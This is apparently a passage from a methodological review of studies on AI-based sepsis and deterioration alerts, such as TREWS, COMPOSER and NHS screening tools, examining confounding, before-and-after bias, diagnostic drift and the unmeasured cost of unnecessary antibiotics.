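The best-known result comes from the Johns Hopkins team, which studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Of those whose alert a provider confirmed within three hours, 14.6% died in hospital, compared with 19.2% of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, the difference was 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). The relative reduction is 18.7% in the paper's abstract and 18.2% in its results section. Patients with prompt confirmation also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

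In a related analysis, the team found that the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter (1.66 to 2.00) when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours than when the provider dismissed it or nobody responded within that time.

Neither figure measures the effect of the alert, because all these patients had an alert. If TREWS had helped every flagged patient equally, this comparison would have shown no benefit. And if dismissing an alert made some doctors slower to reconsider sepsis, the resulting harm would have looked like a benefit of confirming the alert.

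Confirming an alert is also closer to a diagnosis than to a treatment, because a doctor who confirms has concluded that the patient has sepsis and orders antibiotics for that reason. Many of these doctors would have concluded the same without the alert, so the 1.85 hours partly measures how much sooner doctors treat patients they believe to be septic.

The patients also differed between the groups. Lactate was raised in 75% of those with prompt confirmation and 61% of the others, which suggests that the first group had more obvious cases. But raised lactate is also linked to a higher risk of death, so by itself it should have made deaths more common in the first group. The other patients were probably sicker in other ways, since adjustment shrank the mortality gap from 4.6 percentage points to 3.3. This fits the team's earlier finding that providers dismissed alerts more often for severely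 ill patients. Sepsis may be harder to diagnose in people with several serious conditions, who are also more likely to die.

An invented example with 1,000 septic patients shows how large a gap can arise even if confirming an alert has no effect on anyone:

| | Plain cases | Deaths | Confusing cases | Deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 480 | 60 (12.5%) | 160 | 40 (25%) | 100 of 640 (15.6%) |
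| Not confirmed promptly | 120 | 15 (12.5%) | 240 | 60 (25%) | 75 of 360 (20.8%) |

Statistical adjustment can remove this gap only if the record shows which cases were confusing. The record includes lactate and kidney function, but usually not how the patient looked to the doctor.

An advantage of the comparison is that both groups were in the same hospitals over the same period, so a new treatment protocol or a bad winter is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers regard prompt confirmation as the intended use of the tool, and it is reasonable to ask how patients fare when that happens. But Taj and colleagues rated the study at serious risk of bias, because prompt confirmation may depend on the course of the illness, the clarity of the diagnosis and staffing. The researchers' financial interest in TREWS, mentioned earlier, is another reason to want an independent trial, though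 it doesn't make the result wrong.

Later articles often drop these qualifications. Mirugwe calls the study a "prospective multisite trial" that showed reduced sepsis mortality. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, a 2025 review, attributes the 18.2% reduction to implementing TREWS. It says the reduction occurred among "patients who responded promptly to the alert", but clinicians, not patients, responded to the alerts.

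A Korean study of a model that predicts cardiac arrest, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), has the same weakness. The model flagged 2,906 ward patients, and staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours. The researchers called these patients the guided group and the rest "usual care", although the model had flagged both groups. Cardiac arrests were about half as common in the guided group (1.06% against 2.07%, or roughly 15 arrests against 31). The study compared two groups of patients, not one hospital before and after a change, although the researchers write that the incidence "significantly decreased".

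### Before and after COMPOSER

In San Diego, Boussina and colleagues studied whether turning on alerts from COMPOSER, the neural network that alerts emergency nurses, helps. They compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the alert went live with 1,152 from the 145 days after. The death rate fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers instead compared the 9.5% with a forecast of the death rate without the alert. They fitted a statistical model to the monthly figures from before the launch. The model accounted for the season, the trend over time, how busy the departments were, and the patients' age, sex, other illnesses, organ function and COVID-19 status. It forecast a death rate of 11.4% (9.8% to 13.0%), so the estimated benefit was 1.9 percentage points (0.3 to 3.5). This is a relative reduction of 17%, or 22 fewer deaths in five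 months.

More than half of that benefit, 1.1 of the 1.9 percentage points, comes from a rise in deaths that the model predicted but did not happen. The prediction is sensible because the alert went live in December and septic patients tend to do worse in winter. But the model's data included only two earlier winters, both during the pandemic. If the death rate would otherwise have stayed at 10.3%, the benefit was 0.8 points and may not have been real.

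The estimate of 22 lives saved also looks high for the number of alerts. At 235 a month, COMPOSER sent about 1,120 alerts during the study. If one in five was correct, as in the model's earlier tests, only about 225 of the 1,152 septic patients had an alert. At the forecast death rate, about 26 of them would have died, so the alert would have had to prevent 22 of those 26 deaths. If half the alerts were correct, it would still have had to prevent about a third of deaths among the septic patients it flagged. These patients may have been sicker than average, and the launch may have led staff to watch more closely for sepsis in all patients. Either would make the estimate easier to believe.

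Treatment improved less than the death rate did. On-time antibiotics reached 84.6% of patients, compared with a forecast of 82.8%, a difference of at most about 21 patients. Among patients with shock or low blood pressure, 59.3% got the full volume of fluid on time, compared with a forecast of 53.9%. Staff completed all the recommended steps for 53.4% of patients, five percentage points above the forecast. Admissions to intensive care did not change significantly.

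Boussina and colleagues suggest that the alert saved lives because patients received antibiotics earlier when a nurse promised to notify the doctor, but that comparison has the same problem as the TREWS study.

Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the "safety net" hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. An alert might well help more there, but the difference could also be chance. Both emergency departments had the alert, so there was no comparison group from the same months. The researchers say no other improvement project was running at the time, but the launch included training and frequent feedback for nurses. Five months is also too short to know whether the effect would last.

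Taj and colleagues rated this study at moderate risk of bias, a better rating than they gave the TREWS study. They declined to average the two results because the TREWS study compares patients by what clinicians did after an alert, while this one compares periods with and without alerts.

### How an alert can lower the death rate without saving anyone

Before-and-after studies can also be misleading if the alert changes which patients are diagnosed with sepsis. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 1,000 patients a year and 200 of them die, a death rate of 20%. After it introduces an alert, doctors also diagnose sepsis in 300 patients a year with milder illness, whom they would previously have recorded as having pneumonia or a urinary infection. Six of these patients die. The death rate is now 206 out of 1,300, or 15.8%, a relative fall of 21%, even though the alert has saved no lives.

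Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, studied NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England. After trusts introduced a sepsis screening tool, the number of patients with a sepsis code in their records rose. The number of deaths among these patients also rose, but the share who died fell. The number of patients with a sepsis code rose again when the national coding rules changed. Some digital tools enter the code automatically when a clinician responds to the alert.

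A good alert can also make the death rate look worse. If early treatment prevents organ failure in 100 patients who would have survived anyway, they never count as septic. The hospital in the example would then have 200 deaths among 900 septic patients, or 22%.

In San Diego, the number of septic patients rose from about 7.2 a day before the alert to 7.9 after it, or roughly 110 extra patients over the study, perhaps only because it was winter. If the alert had added all of them to the count and only 2% had died, they would account for nearly half of the estimated fall in deaths. This is probably too pessimistic, because Boussina and colleagues counted patients as septic only if they had at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, which excludes most precautionary treatment. The patients' typical organ-dysfunction scores and lactate levels were also the same before and after the alert.

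A safer approach is to count deaths in a group whose membership the alert can hardly affect, such as everyone admitted with a serious infection, whether or not clinicians diagnosed sepsis.

### The English studies

Honeyford and colleagues took this approach with the records of about 718,000 patients at four trusts between 2010 and early 2020. They used a published list of codes for bacterial infections that can lead to sepsis, and counted deaths in hospital within 30 days of admission. They used a method called interrupted time series, in which they estimated each trust's trend in deaths before the change, projected it forward and compared it with what happened.

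At the three trusts that introduced a sepsis tool, the odds of death were 5–12% lower afterwards. Once the researchers allowed for existing trends, the reduction was significant at two of the three, A and C. Trust A's tool was on paper, so this is not a result about digital alerts alone. When the researchers also adjusted for the mix of patients, only Trust C still had a significant reduction:

| Trust | What changed | Odds ratio for death (95% CI) |
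|---|---|---|
| A | Paper screening tool, April 2016 | 0.93 (0.82–1.05) |
| B | Digital alert adapted from a similar tool, May 2016 | 0.96 (0.88–1.05) |
| C | Digital alert supplied with the record software, April 2017 | 0.83 (0.75–0.91) |
| D | New electronic records without a sepsis tool, March 2019 | 1.27 (1.01–1.61) |

The ratio for Trust C implies a 17% reduction in the odds of death, although the paper's text gives 14%. The trust's crude death rate fell only from 5.0% to 4.8%. Deaths there had been increasing before the alert, so, as in San Diego, much of the estimated benefit comes from comparing the results with a projected rise.

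Trust C also turned its alert on in the same month that national guidance on coding sepsis changed. The infection list should be less sensitive to such changes than sepsis codes are, but the study can't fully separate the two events. At Trust D, the odds of death apparently rose by 27% when it introduced electronic records, and the researchers put this down to changes in coding and recording. If they are right, such changes could also produce a fall of 17%.

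The researchers also checked patients with bleeding in the upper gut and no serious infection, whom a sepsis tool should not help. Deaths in this group did not fall significantly, which is some evidence against a general improvement in care as the explanation for the results. At Trusts A and B, the tools were associated with fewer deaths among older patients but not younger ones. This difference may be real, but it did not appear at Trust C, where the overall result was strongest.

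In an earlier London study (2020), some of the same researchers used the gradual introduction of a digital alert to compare patients who met its criteria when it was active with those who met them when it was not. They gave more weight to patients who resembled those in the other group, and found a 23% lower risk of death within 30 days when the alert was active. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert*, a summary of the regional programme, reports a 14% reduction in hospital deaths, which may come from a different analysis.

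### Choosing patients by their score

The London study avoided part of the case-mix problem by selecting patients who had triggered the alert, whatever their doctors later diagnosed. A larger Kaiser Permanente study also selected patients this way. It covered 19 hospitals that introduced a general deterioration model one after another, with nurses reviewing the scores remotely. Taj and colleagues report that 15,487 hospital stays reached the alert threshold where the programme was running, and 28,462 where it had not yet started. The risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the programme (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). However, the hospitals did not join in random order, and those that joined early may have had better staffing or computer systems.

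A staggered introduction of another deterioration model at three Korean hospitals had a similar result. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) covers 164,761 ward admissions and reports 15% fewer deaths in hospital after adjustment.

A Stanford study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. Suppose an alert fires at a score of 60. A patient who scores 59 is about as ill as one who scores 60, but only the second triggers the alert. If patients just above the threshold do clearly better than those just below, the alert is the most likely reason.

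*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* evaluated an alert, based on the Epic Deterioration Index, that led a nurse and a doctor to discuss the patient together. According to The Hospitalist, the study ran from January 2021 to November 2022 and included 9,938 patients, but Kosmidis and colleagues note that the main comparison used only the 963 patients whose scores were near the alert threshold. For these patients, the alert was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

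This design deals with confounding much better than the TREWS comparison, because the software determined who got an alert. The researchers found no jump at the threshold in measured patient characteristics, and unmeasured ones should not jump there either. The alert also could not add milder cases to one side of the threshold, because patients were included based on their score.

The outcome measure is a weaker point because rapid response calls and transfers are clinicians' decisions. Once a doctor and nurse have met about a patient, they may see less need to call the response team, even if the patient is no better. The main measure did not include deaths. The result also applies only to patients near the threshold. Patients with much higher scores may gain less, because staff have probably noticed them already.

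Kosmidis and colleagues list no sepsis study of this kind, although many hospitals already have the data. A hospital with a fixed threshold for sepsis alerts could compare deaths among all patients just above and just below it, without withholding any alerts. Detecting a difference would require many patients, so several hospitals would probably have to pool their records.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

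*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies with 19,580 patients. In the 18 studies that reported deaths, the pooled risk of death was 19% lower with alerts (relative risk 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). One table prints the relative risk as 0.71, evidently by mistake.

Only one of the 22 studies, the MetroHealth trial, was randomised. Most of the others were retrospective, and several selected patients by their discharge diagnosis, which an alert can change. Only 12 studies tested electronic alerts, while the rest used manual methods, such as an announcement to the emergency department. The pooled figure is therefore weak evidence about trained models.

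The reviewers nevertheless rated 16 of the 22 studies at low risk of bias. That is hard to accept because, as Taj and colleagues point out, the scale the reviewers used reserves "low risk" for studies comparable to a well-conducted randomised trial. Averaging studies narrows the margin of error, but if most of them are biased in the same direction, the average will also be biased that way.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that electronic alerts were more strongly associated with fewer deaths than manual alerts were. The relative risk was 0.78 (0.67 to 0.92) for electronic alerts and 0.86 (0.68 to 1.07) for manual ones. Only the first is statistically significant, but the difference between the two is well within what chance would produce.

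Patients in hospitals with alerts were also 52% more likely to get antibiotics within the time limit. However, the studies varied widely, and they showed signs that favourable antibiotic results were more likely to be published. By contrast, the randomised trials that Ein Alshaeba and colleagues pooled showed no significant effect on antibiotic timing or deaths.

A broader review, *Patient Benefits in the Context of Sepsis-Related AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Raszke, Giebel and colleagues, 2026), found 20 quantitative studies, 13 of them retrospective. It included only articles that described a benefit to patients, so it is a useful catalogue of claimed benefits but can't show how often hospitals tried a model and saw no benefit.

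### Unnecessary antibiotics

The TREWS and COMPOSER outcome studies could not have detected the main harm of false alerts, because they included only patients with sepsis. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics to someone who has heart failure rather than sepsis, that patient does not appear in the results.

If one alert in five was correct, about 900 of the 1,120 alerts in San Diego were for patients without sepsis. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study what happened to such patients, including whether they got unnecessary antibiotics. The Johns Hopkins researchers left that question to future work because they had no good measure of overprescribing. Providers there confirmed more than 5,000 alerts for patients who did not meet the chart definition of sepsis. Some of these patients will have had infections that needed antibiotics, but nobody has reported how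 many did not need them.

Faster treatment can count as a success even when the treatment is unnecessary. ARC Northwest London reports that patients flagged by the alert were 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour. That is good for those who had sepsis, but the figure also includes flagged patients who had no infection.

There is little direct evidence, and the results from SCREEN and the earlier hospital study mentioned with it are mixed. Kim and colleagues call for research on false alerts and overprescribing.

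A hospital could start by using its own records to compare total days of antibiotics among all its patients, not just those with sepsis, before and after the alert was introduced. It could also count how many courses began soon after an alert and stopped within two days because doctors had found no infection. Some of those short courses would be reasonable precautions, since doctors often have to start treatment before test results are back. But if their number rose sharply after the alert went live and deaths did not fall, the hospital would have good reason to raise the alert threshold.
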